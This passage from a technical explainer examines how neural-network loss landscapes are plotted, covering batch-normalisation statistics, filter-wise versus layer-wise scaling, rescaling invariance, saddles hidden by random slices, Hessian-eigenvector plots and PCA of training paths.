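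The stored values fit the trained network at the centre of the plot. Away from the centre, the filters give different outputs, but the stored values stay the same. In the earlier example, a filter's outputs grew from 2, 4 and 6 to 20, 40 and 60. If a perturbation causes that change, normalising with fresh statistics still gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but normalising with the stored ones gives about 9.8, 22 and 34. The next layer receives these inflated values and may inflate them again.

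Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, found that this can make the loss away from the centre so large that the plot contains no useful information, an effect Gabdullin calls "value explosion". The paper includes plots of six kinds of network along random directions that were unscaled, scaled weight by weight, or scaled by filter using either the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the L2 norm (the one in Li and colleagues' formula).

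| Network | Explodes with fresh batch statistics | Explodes with stored statistics | Scaling that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Yes | Yes | Weight by weight |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | Weight by weight |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | Yes | By filter, L1 norm |
| ResNet | No | Yes | None of the four |
| MobileNet | No | No | Not needed |
| Vision transformer | No | No | Not needed |

Filter normalisation with the L2 norm did not prevent the explosion in any of the four affected networks. It limits how much the weights change but not how much a layer's outputs change. Plotting along directions taken from the Hessian sometimes helped.

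Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, however. The standard versions of LeNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet have no batch-normalisation layers, so the choice of statistics makes no difference to them. Of the networks in the table, only the ResNet explodes with stored statistics and behaves normally with fresh ones. MobileNet does have batch normalisation but never explodes, probably because its standard version uses an activation function that caps values at 6.

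The range of the plot also matters a great deal. Gabdullin let a and b run from −20 to 20, so at the edge each perturbation is 20 times as large as the filter. If every layer then multiplies its outputs by about 20, ten layers multiply them by about 10 trillion. At the edge of Li and colleagues' usual range, −1 to 1, a filter is about √2 times as long as before, and ten layers that each multiply their outputs by √2 give a factor of 32. With 40 steps between −20 and 20, their usual range would cover only about three grid points on each axis. Gabdullin tried leaving the batch-normalisation parameters unperturbed, as Li and colleagues do, but this didn't help, and Gabdullin suggests that the wide range is part of the reason. The result is therefore a strong reason to distrust wide plots, but a weaker reason to distrust plots from −1 to 1.

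Li and colleagues argue that batch normalisation "can be ignored" in their plots because filter normalisation already removes the effect of weight size. This argument covers rescaled copies of a network, but not the problem that batch normalisation's stored statistics no longer fit the perturbed filters. When they plotted lines between two solutions, they did interpolate the stored statistics along with the weights. Otherwise, the plot would give the wrong loss at the two ends.

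### Three choices of statistics

Gabdullin's most reliable remedy was to plot in train mode, with fresh statistics from each batch. The objection is that people use trained networks in eval mode, so the plot doesn't show the network as it is used. Gabdullin replies that the explosion is an artefact of changing the weights by hand. Inputs in real use go through preprocessing that keeps them in a normal range, and fresh statistics do something similar for the perturbed layers. Gabdullin concedes that this doesn't settle the matter. Running a network in train mode also overwrites its stored statistics, even if no weight changes, so its later results in eval mode are different. A user described this problem in the PyTorch forum thread *Resnet101 sensitive to previous evaluations in train mode?*

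Another option is to recompute the stored statistics at every grid point and then measure the loss in eval mode. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does this with an extra pass over the data and compares the result with plots that keep the old statistics. The extra pass raises the total for a 51 by 51 grid from 2,601 passes to 5,202. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) similarly recomputes the statistics at each point on a curve between two networks, by running one epoch of training with all learnable parameters frozen. Recomputing the statistics answers most of the objection to train mode, because every point on the plot is then a network that someone could use. For networks with batch normalisation, it seems the best of the three options if the computing budget allows it.

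### Software

Li and colleagues' code is still available, but they wrote it for PyTorch 0.4 and last changed it in April 2022, according to a 2024 Ecosyste.ms record. A smaller Python library on PyPI, loss-landscapes, draws a filter-normalised random plane with a single function call. Gabdullin's tool extends this library with Hessian directions and other ways of scaling. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program that shows contour plots for many trained networks at once, next to other measurements, including how similar the networks' internal features are and whether paths of low loss connect the networks.

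*Landscaper*, by Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), usually samples the loss along two to five directions, taken from the Hessian instead of drawn at random. Nobody can look at a five-dimensional surface directly, so Landscaper describes how its valleys connect. If water rose through the slice, a pool would form at each minimum, and two pools would join when the water reached the saddle between them. A merge tree records which pools join and at what loss. The persistence of a minimum is the height from its bottom to the saddle where its pool joins another, and a persistence barcode draws one bar of that length for each minimum. The software requires PyTorch 2.0 or later, according to PyPI, and version 1.3.1 came out in January 2026.

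Chen and colleagues also condense the tree into one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = (1/|S|) Σ (pᵢ/R)(wᵢ/N),

where |S| is the number of pairs of a minimum and its saddle, pᵢ the persistence of pair i, R the range of loss values in the slice, wᵢ the number of grid points that belong to the minimum, and N the total number of grid points. A valley with persistence 0.5, in a slice where the loss ranges over 2, that holds 200 of 1,000 points contributes 0.05. Chen and colleagues read a low value as a sign of a smooth surface. But the formula takes an average, so many small dents can lower it. If we add a dent with persistence 0.1 and 50 points to the example, SMAD falls from 0.05 to about 0.026, although the surface has become rougher.

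On a 20-layer ResNet, skip connections lowered SMAD about fortyfold on average, consistent with the smoother plots that Li and colleagues reported. The values without skip connections varied widely between training runs, at 0.0057 ± 0.0098, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a model that predicts the outcome of chemical reactions, valleys that looked separate in three dimensions were connected in five, so a barrier in a low-dimensional slice can be an artefact of the slice.

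Each added dimension multiplies the number of grid points, so plots in more dimensions need a coarser grid. With 51 points per axis, a three-dimensional grid has 132,651 points and a five-dimensional one has about 345 million. In Chen and colleagues' timings on one A100 GPU, a two-dimensional slice took 73 seconds and a three-dimensional one took 927 seconds, plus 110 seconds to find the top three Hessian directions. They acknowledge that sparser sampling can miss fine structure. This includes thin barriers, so a connection found in five dimensions is more convincing if it still appears on a finer grid.

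## Why scaling by filter works better than scaling by layer

Filter normalisation scales a random direction to match the network one filter at a time, but the scaling can also use larger or smaller groups of weights. Gabdullin's *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks* offers a choice of single weights, filters, layers or the whole model. Li and colleagues chose filters over layers because the resulting plots agreed better with test error. A stronger reason is that layer-wise scaling can produce very different plots for two networks that compute the same function, in cases where filter-wise scaling produces identical ones. A short calculation shows this, and also shows where filter normalisation fails.

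### The average curvature of a random slice

At the centre of a one-dimensional slice f(a) = L(θ* + ad), the curvature is dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. It varies from one random direction to the next, but its average has a simple form. Written out, dᵀHd is the sum of H_kl·d_k·d_l over all pairs of weights k and l. The entries of an unscaled Gaussian direction are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so d_k·d_l averages 1 when k and l are the same weight and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

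E[dᵀHd] = tr(H) (no scaling).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, arrive at the same trace when they estimate how much random noise in the weights raises the training loss. They leave out a factor of ½, which doesn't affect comparisons. They also criticise the trace as a measure of sharpness, because using it means assuming that noise of the same size suits every weight.

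Layer-wise scaling divides the random numbers for layer i by their norm and multiplies them by the norm of the layer's weights, ‖θ_i‖. The division leaves a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared entries add up to 1, so each of the n_i entries has an average square of 1/n_i, and the product of two different entries averages 0. The multiplication then makes every average square ‖θ_i‖² times as large. The draws for different layers are independent, so the terms that link two layers average out:

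E[dᵀHd] = Σ_i (‖θ_i‖²/n_i)·tr(H_ii) (by layer).

Here H_ii is the block of the Hessian that belongs to layer i. The same steps for filter j of layer i, which has n_ij weights, give

E[dᵀHd] = Σ_ij (‖θ_ij‖²/n_ij)·tr(H_ij,ij) (by filter).

Both scalings multiply the curvature of each group by ‖θ‖²/n, the group's mean squared weight. If a rescaling multiplies every weight in a group by α without changing the loss, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of α² and the trace shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays the same. This holds only if the rescaling covers the whole group.

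### Two filters in one layer

Suppose a layer has two filters of n weights each and is followed by batch normalisation. Each filter has norm 1 and a Hessian trace of t. If we multiply one filter's weights by 10, batch normalisation cancels the change, so the network computes the same function, but that filter now has norm 10 and trace t/100.

| Scaling | Average curvature before | Average curvature after |
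|---|---|---|
| None | 2t | 1.01t |
| By layer | 2t/n | about 51t/n |
| By filter | 2t/n | 2t/n |

With filter-wise scaling, the enlarged filter contributes (100/n)·(t/100) = t/n, as before. With layer-wise scaling, the layer's squared norm rises from 2 to 101, and its trace falls from 2t to 1.01t. The average curvature becomes (101/2n)·1.01t, or about 51t/n. The valley therefore looks about a fifth as wide, although the function has not changed.

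Nearly all of the increase comes from the filter that kept its size. Layer-wise scaling gives each filter a perturbation with a typical norm of √(101/2), or about 7.1. That is 71% of the size of the large filter but more than seven times the size of the small one.

If we multiply one filter by α instead of 10, the layer-wise average is (2 + α² + 1/α²)·t/(2n), which is lowest when α = 1. Compared with that minimum, the average is less than 1% higher when α = 1.1 and 56% higher when α = 2. When all the filters in a layer have the same norm and the same number of weights, layer-wise and filter-wise scaling give the same average. The choice between them therefore matters only to the extent that filters within a layer of a trained network differ in norm.

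*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) plots the filter norms of a small convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet, and reports that they can differ a great deal. It warns that noise of equal size can then disturb one filter heavily and another hardly at all. Layer-wise scaling has this problem within each layer.

The example relies on batch normalisation, which cancels the size of each filter separately. Transformers usually have LayerNorm instead, which normalises across the units of a layer for one input at a time. (Li and colleagues use "layer normalization" to mean layer-wise scaling, which is unrelated to LayerNorm.) According to *Layer Normalization* (2016), LayerNorm cancels a rescaling of the whole weight matrix but not of a single unit's weights. For example, if three units give 1, 2 and 3, LayerNorm turns these into about −1.22,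 0 and 1.22, and doubling all three values gives the same result. But if only the first unit doubles, the values 2, 2 and 3 become about −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Enlarging one filter in such a network therefore changes the function, so there is no reason to expect the plot to stay the same. Layer-wise and filter-wise scaling both handle the rescaling that LayerNorm cancels.

### One failing case on VGG-9

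Li and colleagues compared the two scalings on the eight VGG-9 solutions they had also plotted along unscaled directions. They describe one case in which layer-wise scaling fails. They trained two networks using Adam with a batch size of 128, one with a weight decay of 0.0005 and one without. The network with weight decay looks flatter in the layer-wise plot, but its test error is higher, at 7.80% against 7.44%. Li and colleagues conclude that filter normalisation is more accurate.

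This evidence is weak, because the gap of 0.36 percentage points is only 36 of the 10,000 test images, and another training run with the same settings could have given a different result. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, mostly five times each, and found standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.24 points in test accuracy. The standard deviation was about 0.2 for their ResNet-20 and ResNet-56. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a gap of 0.36 could easily be chance. For VGG-19, which is more similar to VGG-9, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.09, which would make chance a less likely explanation. However, two of the five VGG-19 runs failed completely, and none of the eight networks was trained with Adam.

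Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 28 pairs formed by the eight solutions each scaling puts in the right order, or how much the filter norms vary within the two networks. If uneven filter norms caused layer-wise scaling to fail, the norms should be more uneven in the network without weight decay, because unevenness makes a valley look sharper under that scaling. Anyone with the trained weights could check this. Until someone does, the algebra is a better reason to prefer scaling by filter than this pair of plots.

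### A condition for a valid scaling

Tsuzuku and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both remark that Li and colleagues offered no theory to explain why scaling by filter should help. Kwon and colleagues supply a general condition. Let T_w be a diagonal matrix that adapts a perturbation to the weights w, so that a random vector u becomes T_w·u. For filter normalisation, each diagonal entry is the norm of the filter that contains the weight. Let A be a rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. A valid scaling must satisfy

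T_Aw⁻¹·A = T_w⁻¹

for every such A. This is the same as T_Aw = A·T_w, which means that the perturbation must undergo the same rescaling as the weights. If we perturb the rescaled network, we then get

Aw + T_Aw·u = A(w + T_w·u).

The right-hand side is a rescaled copy of the perturbed original, so both have the same loss. This holds for steps of any length, so the entire plot is the same for both networks. The average-curvature formulas, by contrast, describe only the plot's centre.

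In the two-filter example, A multiplies the weights of one filter by 10. With filter-wise scaling, the diagonal entries of T are 1 for both filters before the change, and 10 and 1 after it, as the condition requires. With layer-wise scaling, every entry is √2, or about 1.41, before the change. The entries should become about 14.1 for the enlarged filter and stay at 1.41 for the other, but they become about 10.05 for both. Kwon and colleagues exclude layer-wise scaling from their method because it fails their condition.

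Layer-wise scaling does pass when the rescaling covers whole layers, as in the transformation that Dinh and colleagues used against the older flatness measures. Tsuzuku and colleagues first derived a measure with exactly this property. They started from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee that limits the test error of a network by its training error, its tolerance to noise in the weights, and a penalty for how precisely the weights must be set. For a layer with weight matrix W, Hessian trace H and noise variance σ², the terms that depend on the noise are

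Hσ² + ‖W‖²/(2λσ²),

where λ is a positive constant in the bound. More noise raises the loss, and less noise raises the penalty. The sum is smallest when σ² = √(‖W‖²/(2λH)). Inserting this value and adding up the layers gives a multiple of

Σ √(‖W‖²·H).

The bound uses the square root of the product of squared norm and trace, and the layer-wise average curvature is the same product divided by the number of weights. The bound therefore gives a reason to multiply curvature by the size of the weights, besides making plots comparable.

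Tsuzuku and colleagues then show that rescaling single hidden units makes this measure unreliable too. Suppose two hidden units each have one incoming and one outgoing weight, all equal to 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, then doing the reverse for the second unit, changes the incoming weights to (10, 0.1) and the outgoing weights to (0.1, 10). The network still computes the same function, but the norm of each layer rises from about 1.41 to about 10. A layer-wise direction now typically perturbs every weight by about 7, including the two weights of 0.1.

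### Where filter normalisation fails

*Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, 2015) calls this exchange between one unit's incoming and outgoing weights "node-wise rescaling". Filter normalisation handles only the incoming half of the exchange, because a hidden unit's incoming weights form a complete filter, while each outgoing weight is only one entry in a filter of the next layer.

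Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 1) on two hidden units. If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 to compensate, the next-layer weights become (0.1, 1).

| | Weight on first hidden unit | Weight on second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1 | 1 |
| Typical perturbation, by filter | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.1 | 1 |
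| Perturbation needed for the same plot | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical perturbation, by filter | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Typical perturbation, weight by weight | 0.1 | 1 |

The norm of this filter falls from about 1.41 to about 1.005, and filter normalisation spreads the perturbation evenly over both weights. The perturbation to the small weight is therefore about seven times as large as it should be, and the perturbation to the other weight is 29% too small.

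Suppose both hidden units originally output 1 and the scaled direction for this filter is (1, 1). A step of 0.1 then raises the output of the next-layer unit by 0.2. After the rescaling, the hidden units output 10 and 1, and the same random draw gives a direction of about (0.71, 0.71). A step of 0.1 now raises the output by 0.071 × 10 + 0.071 × 1, or about 0.78.

The average curvature is wrong by the same factor as in the layer-wise example. If the Hessian's diagonal entries for the two next-layer weights are both h before the rescaling, the weights contribute (2/2)·2h = 2h. After the rescaling, the entries are 100h and h, and the contribution is (1.01/2)·101h, or about 51h. Filter normalisation fails here because the rescaling covers only part of a group, as it did when layer-wise scaling failed with the two filters. A single rescaled unit matters less when the filter has more inputs. For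 a next-layer filter with 100 weights of 1, the contribution rises only from 100h to about 197h.

Batch normalisation only partly removes this problem. It cancels the size of the incoming filter, so the next layer doesn't have to compensate. But its learned scale and shift for each channel allow a similar rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) points out that a ResNet's output stays the same if we multiply these parameters by α and divide the weights of the next convolutional layer by α. If we do this for all the channels of a layer, every filter in the next layer shrinks as a whole, and filter normalisation compensates. If we do it for one channel, only the weights on that channel shrink, and the example with (0.1, 1) applies again.

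Kwon and colleagues claim more than this for filter-wise scaling. They write that it cancels node-wise scaling and that Li and colleagues' method is "equivalent" to theirs. But the two methods differ in fully connected layers. Kwon and colleagues use a common norm only for the weights of a convolution filter and scale every other weight by its own absolute value. In a network without convolutions, their method therefore scales each weight separately, and it handles the change to (0.1, 1) exactly. Li and colleagues' method does not, because it groups the incoming weights of each neuron.

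In convolutional layers the two methods agree, but the claim of invariance is too strong. A convolution filter contains weights for every incoming channel, so rescaling one channel changes only some of the filter's weights. The claim holds when the rescaling covers a whole filter and batch normalisation absorbs it, but not when the next layer has to compensate for one rescaled channel.

### Scaling weight by weight

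When every weight is its own group, the average curvature becomes

E[dᵀHd] = Σ_k w_k²·H_kk.

In the example, the first next-layer weight contributes h both before the rescaling (1²·h) and after it (0.1²·100h). Node-wise rescaling multiplies each weight by a single factor, so when each weight is its own group, no group can be partly rescaled. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* uses this per-weight scaling because it is invariant to the main rescalings of both ResNets and vision transformers.

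Its drawback is that very small weights hardly move, and a weight of zero does not move at all. Kwon and colleagues therefore add a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments, to the absolute value of each weight. This constant spoils the invariance to rescaling for weights of that size or smaller. For example, a weight of 0.001 gets a scale of 0.011. If a rescaling multiplies the weight by 10, the scale should also grow tenfold, to 0.11, but it grows only to 0.02.

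Biases are another exception. They also allow shifts that leave the loss unchanged, and Kwon and colleagues account for these by giving each bias a perturbation of fixed size. But node-wise rescaling multiplies a hidden unit's bias along with its incoming weights, so a fixed perturbation is then the wrong size. Li and colleagues' code avoids this conflict by not perturbing the biases, which leaves nothing to rescale. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues describe Kwon and colleagues' method as only "partly scale-invariant" in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023).

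### Does the choice matter in training?

Some training methods also perturb the weights, which gives another way to compare the scalings. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steps to a nearby point where the loss is higher, then updates the original weights with the gradient from that point. This favours regions where the loss stays low after a perturbation. SAM uses a fixed step length, while ASAM, Kwon and colleagues' method, scales the step to the weights.

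Layer-wise scaling does well in this setting, even though it fails Kwon and colleagues' condition. Müller and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and reached 78.14% accuracy with layer-wise scaling. Weight-by-weight scaling and unscaled SAM both reached 77.65%, and SGD reached 77.03%. On CIFAR-100 the results were mixed. Across three networks and two kinds of data augmentation, layer-wise scaling beat one weight-by-weight version in four of six comparisons, but beat another, which they label as the original, in only one. Kwon and colleagues compared weight-by-weight with filter-wise scaling on a wide ResNet and found similar accuracies, with weight-by-weight scaling slightly ahead at one step length.

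These results do not contradict the case for scaling by filter in plots. A plot has to allow a fair comparison between networks whose weights may differ greatly in scale, while a training method only has to find a good solution for one network. Müller and colleagues also tuned the step length separately for each method, which can make up for differences in the overall size of the perturbation.

Scale can still matter in training if nobody adjusts the step length. Kwon and colleagues show this with the loss |w₁·ReLU(w₂) − 0.04|, starting from (0.2, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.033), where the product of the weights is almost the same. With a step length of 0.05, SAM failed to reach the valley from the second point. ASAM reached it from both, and its suitable step lengths did not depend on the starting point.

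### Balancing a network before plotting it

Another approach is to put each network into a standard form before measuring its sharpness. Bisla and colleagues do this by balancing the network, which means giving the incoming weights of its units roughly equal norms. They divide each filter's parameters by their norm, then multiply the filter's output by that norm after the activation function. When they checked this on an 18-layer ResNet, the loss was 0.001463 before balancing and 0.001462 after, so the function had barely changed.

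In their own training method, they instead scale random noise by filter norm, and they report better final performance than with equal noise for all weights. They say this is equivalent to adding equal noise to a balanced network, which is true only if the norm sets the standard deviation of the noise. Taken literally, their formula makes the norm the variance, so a filter with ten times the norm would get noise only about 3.2 times as large.

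Pittorino and colleagues' normalisation removes the failure in the (0.1, 1) example by moving each factor into the next layer. Suppose the first hidden unit originally had incoming weights of norm 1. In the rescaled copy their norm is 10, so the normalisation divides them by 10 and multiplies the outgoing weight by 10, which turns (0.1, 1) back into (1, 1). The original and the copy then have the same weights, so the same random direction gives the same plot for both, whichever scaling is used.

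Pittorino and colleagues also plotted the training error on planes through one of their flat solutions and one of their sharp ones. The low-error regions around the two solutions had the expected relative sizes only after normalisation. Balancing takes a single pass over the weights, which is negligible computation compared with the thousands of passes over the data that a plot requires. It is therefore worth doing before drawing a filter-normalised plot of a ReLU network that has no batch normalisation.

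## What a random slice shows of the curvature, and what it hides

Scaling by filter makes the plots of two networks comparable, but each plot shows only one plane through a space with perhaps a million dimensions. A random direction mixes the steep and flat directions of the surface, so the plot shows an average of their curvatures. This average can hide very steep directions, flat valleys and downhill routes.

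### All the eigenvalues in one number

The Hessian's eigenvectors v₁, …, v_n are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the curvature along vᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ. If cᵢ is the component of a direction d along vᵢ, the curvature of a slice along d is

dᵀHd = Σ λᵢcᵢ².

Every eigenvalue contributes to the curvature with a non-negative weight cᵢ². For an unscaled Gaussian direction, each cᵢ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, because a Gaussian vector has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes. The weights therefore average 1, so the average curvature is again the trace. For a random direction of length 1, the average curvature is the trace divided by n, which is the mean eigenvalue.

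Suppose a network has a million parameters, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999,999 eigenvalues of zero. The average curvature along a random unit direction is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. A step of 0.1 along the steep eigenvector raises the loss by 5, while the same step along a typical random direction raises it by about 0.000005. Trying more random directions won't find the steep one, because for a slice to have a curvature of just 1, the direction's component along the steep eigenvector would have to be more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

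A second network, with a million eigenvalues of 0.001, has the same average curvature but no steep direction. A reader can distinguish the two networks from several slices but not from one, because the curvature is 0.001 along every unit direction in the second network and varies widely between directions in the first. If k equal eigenvalues account for all the curvature, the standard deviation between slices is √(2/k) times the average, or 141% for k = 1 and 14% for k = 100. The ten similar curves that Li and colleagues plotted for VGG-9 therefore suggest that its curvature comes from more than one or two directions.

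With filter normalisation, the slice's curvature is an average of the eigenvalues of THT instead of those of the Hessian H, where T is the diagonal matrix of filter norms. As long as no filter is zero, THT has the same numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues as the Hessian restricted to the weights that the plot perturbs. Scaling therefore cannot remove a downhill direction from the surface, but it can change whether uphill or downhill directions dominate the average.

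Random planes can miss long, level valleys in the loss. The networks trained to satisfy physical equations had such valleys, even though their loss looked convex in nine random planes around each solution. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues at these solutions were close to zero, and a few were large. The paper also describes moving away from each solution by always following the eigenvector with the smallest absolute eigenvalue. This path got about 20 units away from a solution whose own norm was about 8, and the loss changed by less than a billionth.

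### What a convex-looking slice proves

If a function is convex, every slice through it is convex too, so a single hill or saddle in a slice proves that the full surface is not convex. At any one point, the curvature along a direction in the slice, Σ λᵢcᵢ², can be negative only if at least one eigenvalue is negative. But it can be positive even when many eigenvalues are negative, because large positive ones can outweigh them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a convex-looking plot means only that positive curvatures dominate.

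"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" tested whether its plots hid much negative curvature by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian, λ_min and λ_max, across the plotted planes and mapping the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. Negative eigenvalues were insignificant next to the positive ones where the plots looked convex, and there was strong negative curvature where they looked chaotic. For DenseNet, an image network whose skip connections differ from ResNet's, the ratio stayed below 1% over a large region.

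This check is much stronger evidence than the plots, because the two eigenvalues cover every direction at a point, including those outside the plane. But a ratio below 1% does not mean the surface is convex there. If the largest eigenvalue is 5,000, the smallest could still be almost −50. The ratio also does not show how many eigenvalues are negative, so a point with one direction of slight negative curvature can have the same colour on the map as a point with 10,000.

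### Saddles that look like minima

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, studied how often a random plane shows a saddle point as a saddle. A slice along two directions η and δ has its own Hessian, with A = ηᵀHη and C = δᵀHδ on the diagonal and B = ηᵀHδ off it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures of the plot, the largest and smallest curvatures within the plane:

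κ± = ½(A + C ± √(4B² + (A − C)²)).

The plot shows a saddle when κ₊ and κ₋ have opposite signs. For Gaussian directions, A and C both equal the trace of the full Hessian on average, and B is zero on average, so the average plot curves equally in all directions. In that average plot, a saddle in the full loss surface looks like a minimum if the trace is positive, a maximum if it is negative, and a flat area if the positive and negative curvatures cancel.

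Individual planes differ from the average, so Böttcher and Wheeler also simulated them for an artificial saddle:

L(θ) = ½θ_N·(Σ_up θᵢ² − Σ_down θᵢ²).

At the point where the last parameter θ_N is 1 and all the others are 0, every upward direction has a curvature of 1 and every downward direction a curvature of −1.

| Upward directions | Downward directions | Trace | Random planes that show a saddle |
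|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | About 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | About 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | Practically none |

The result in the middle row comes from 10,000 random planes. Although 800 of the 1,800 curved directions lead downhill, nearly every plane shows a minimum. The 2022 paper misprints the number of downward directions as 900, which Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, correct to 800. The difference matters, as a rough formula for the share of planes that show a saddle makes clear:

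(1/√2)·exp(−tr(H)²/(4Σλᵢ²)).

The estimate treats A, B and C as Gaussian, which is reasonable when many directions contribute similar amounts. With 800 downward directions it gives about 0.3%, close to the simulation, but with 900 it gives 19%.

The formula also gives 71% for the balanced saddle, which agrees with the first row. Böttcher and Wheeler's general statement that random planes rarely identify saddles is therefore too strong. A random plane usually reveals a saddle if its upward and downward curvatures nearly cancel, and hides it if either kind clearly dominates. Trained networks are in the second group because their few large eigenvalues are positive.

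### A dispute about wording

Li and colleagues write that the principal curvatures of a random plot are weighted averages of the full surface's principal curvatures, with chi-square random variables as weights. (A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard Gaussian variable.) Böttcher and Wheeler object that the plot's principal curvatures depend on weighted averages of the Hessian's entries and are not weighted averages of its eigenvalues.

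Along a single random Gaussian direction, the curvature of the loss equals Σ λᵢcᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, cᵢ are the direction's components along the corresponding eigenvectors, and each cᵢ² is a chi-square variable. "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" describes this curvature as a weighted average of the full surface's principal curvatures, which is right except that it is a weighted sum until we divide it by the number of parameters.

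The objection is partly right for a plane. Each principal curvature is the curvature along some direction u in the plane, so it still equals Σ λᵢ(u·vᵢ)², a sum of the eigenvalues with non-negative weights. A non-convex slice therefore still proves that the surface is non-convex. But u is the direction of greatest or least curvature in the plane, so it depends on the Hessian, and the weights no longer follow the chi-square distribution. This changes the calculation of how often a saddle appears.

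The average curvature can also be used to estimate the Hessian's trace. Böttcher and Wheeler fit parabolas to the loss at 50 points between −0.05 and 0.05 along random lines, then average the curvatures. On their artificial saddles, this converged about as fast as the standard approach, Hutchinson's method, which averages zᵀHz over random vectors z. Fitting parabolas requires only loss values, but the range has to be narrow enough for the loss to be close to quadratic.

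They conclude that flatness in a random slice is not an advisable measure of generalisation. This does not follow from the geometry alone. The average curvature could predict test error even when it hides a saddle, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Plotting along the Hessian's eigenvectors

To make saddles visible, Böttcher and Wheeler plot the loss along two eigenvectors of the Hessian H, one for the largest positive eigenvalue and one for the most negative. For ResNet-56, which has 855,770 parameters, the full Hessian would have about 732 billion entries, but the method doesn't need to store it. The product Hv can be computed for any vector v by differentiating the loss, taking the dot product of the gradient with v, and differentiating again. An iterative algorithm uses these products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. Subtracting this value from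 all the eigenvalues and running the algorithm again gives the eigenvalue at the other end of the range.

For ResNet-56, the first run gives an eigenvalue of 5,007.9. After the subtraction, the eigenvalue furthest from zero is −5,024.3, and adding 5,007.9 back gives an eigenvalue of −16.4. The trained network is therefore at a saddle, although it classifies every training image correctly. A filter-normalised random plane around the same network shows a minimum, whether plotted from −1 to 1 or from −0.05 to 0.05. The plane through the two eigenvectors shows the saddle, but the loss falls so slightly in one direction, compared with its steep rise in the other, that the fall is visible only in an enlarged plot.

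The contrast is greater for DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million parameters and extreme eigenvalues of −109.1 and 1,937.5. In magnitude, the negative eigenvalue is 5.6% of the positive one, against 0.3% for ResNet-56. This is also well above the 1% that Li and colleagues reported for a large part of their DenseNet plot, so their result may not hold for every DenseNet or training run. About 0.2 units along the downhill eigenvector, the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the trained network, although a random plane had shown the trained network at or very near the lowest point.

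However, the lower point had a high test loss, so it was not a better network. In two small networks trained to approximate a one-dimensional function, following the downhill eigenvector reduced the training loss by more than 9% and 26%, and the test loss by about 1% and 6%. A random slice can therefore hide a route to a lower training loss, but that route does not always lead to better predictions.

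Eigenvector plots show the two most extreme directions out of hundreds of thousands, so they exaggerate how steeply the loss changes under a typical perturbation. Böttcher and Wheeler also do not rescale the eigenvectors. Their plots can therefore show that a downhill direction exists, but they are no better than unscaled random slices for comparing the sharpness of two networks.

### Training paths and principal components

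A random plane cannot show the path that a network's parameters take during training, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any fixed one. A random plane misses a single steep direction for the same reason. In ResNet-56, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically only 0.0009, so a movement of 10 units during training appears as about 0.009 along a random axis. When Li and colleagues plotted an SGD path in a random plane, they had to zoom in very far to see any movement, and it looked like a random walk.

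Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the training path on one axis from the starting point to the solution and one random axis. The path looks like a straight line only because the random axis captures almost none of its sideways movement.

Li and colleagues instead chose the axes by principal component analysis. They recorded the parameters after every epoch, subtracted the final parameters from each record, and applied the analysis to the differences. The first axis is the direction along which these differences vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. For VGG-9, these two directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation, depending on the training settings.

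In the plots, the paths at first crossed the contours at right angles, as gradient descent without noise would. With small batches and weight decay, they later ran nearly parallel to the contours and circled the solution while the learning rate was high. When the learning rate dropped, the paths bent towards the nearest minimum.

Li and colleagues took the high percentages to mean that training paths lie in a space of very few dimensions, which would fit a wide, nearly convex valley around the solution. But a path that follows no valley can give similar percentages. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in many dimensions also has most of its variance in the first few components. The variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k², so the first two hold about 61% and 15%.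 Their total, 76%, is well within Li and colleagues' range, although the walk has no preferred direction.

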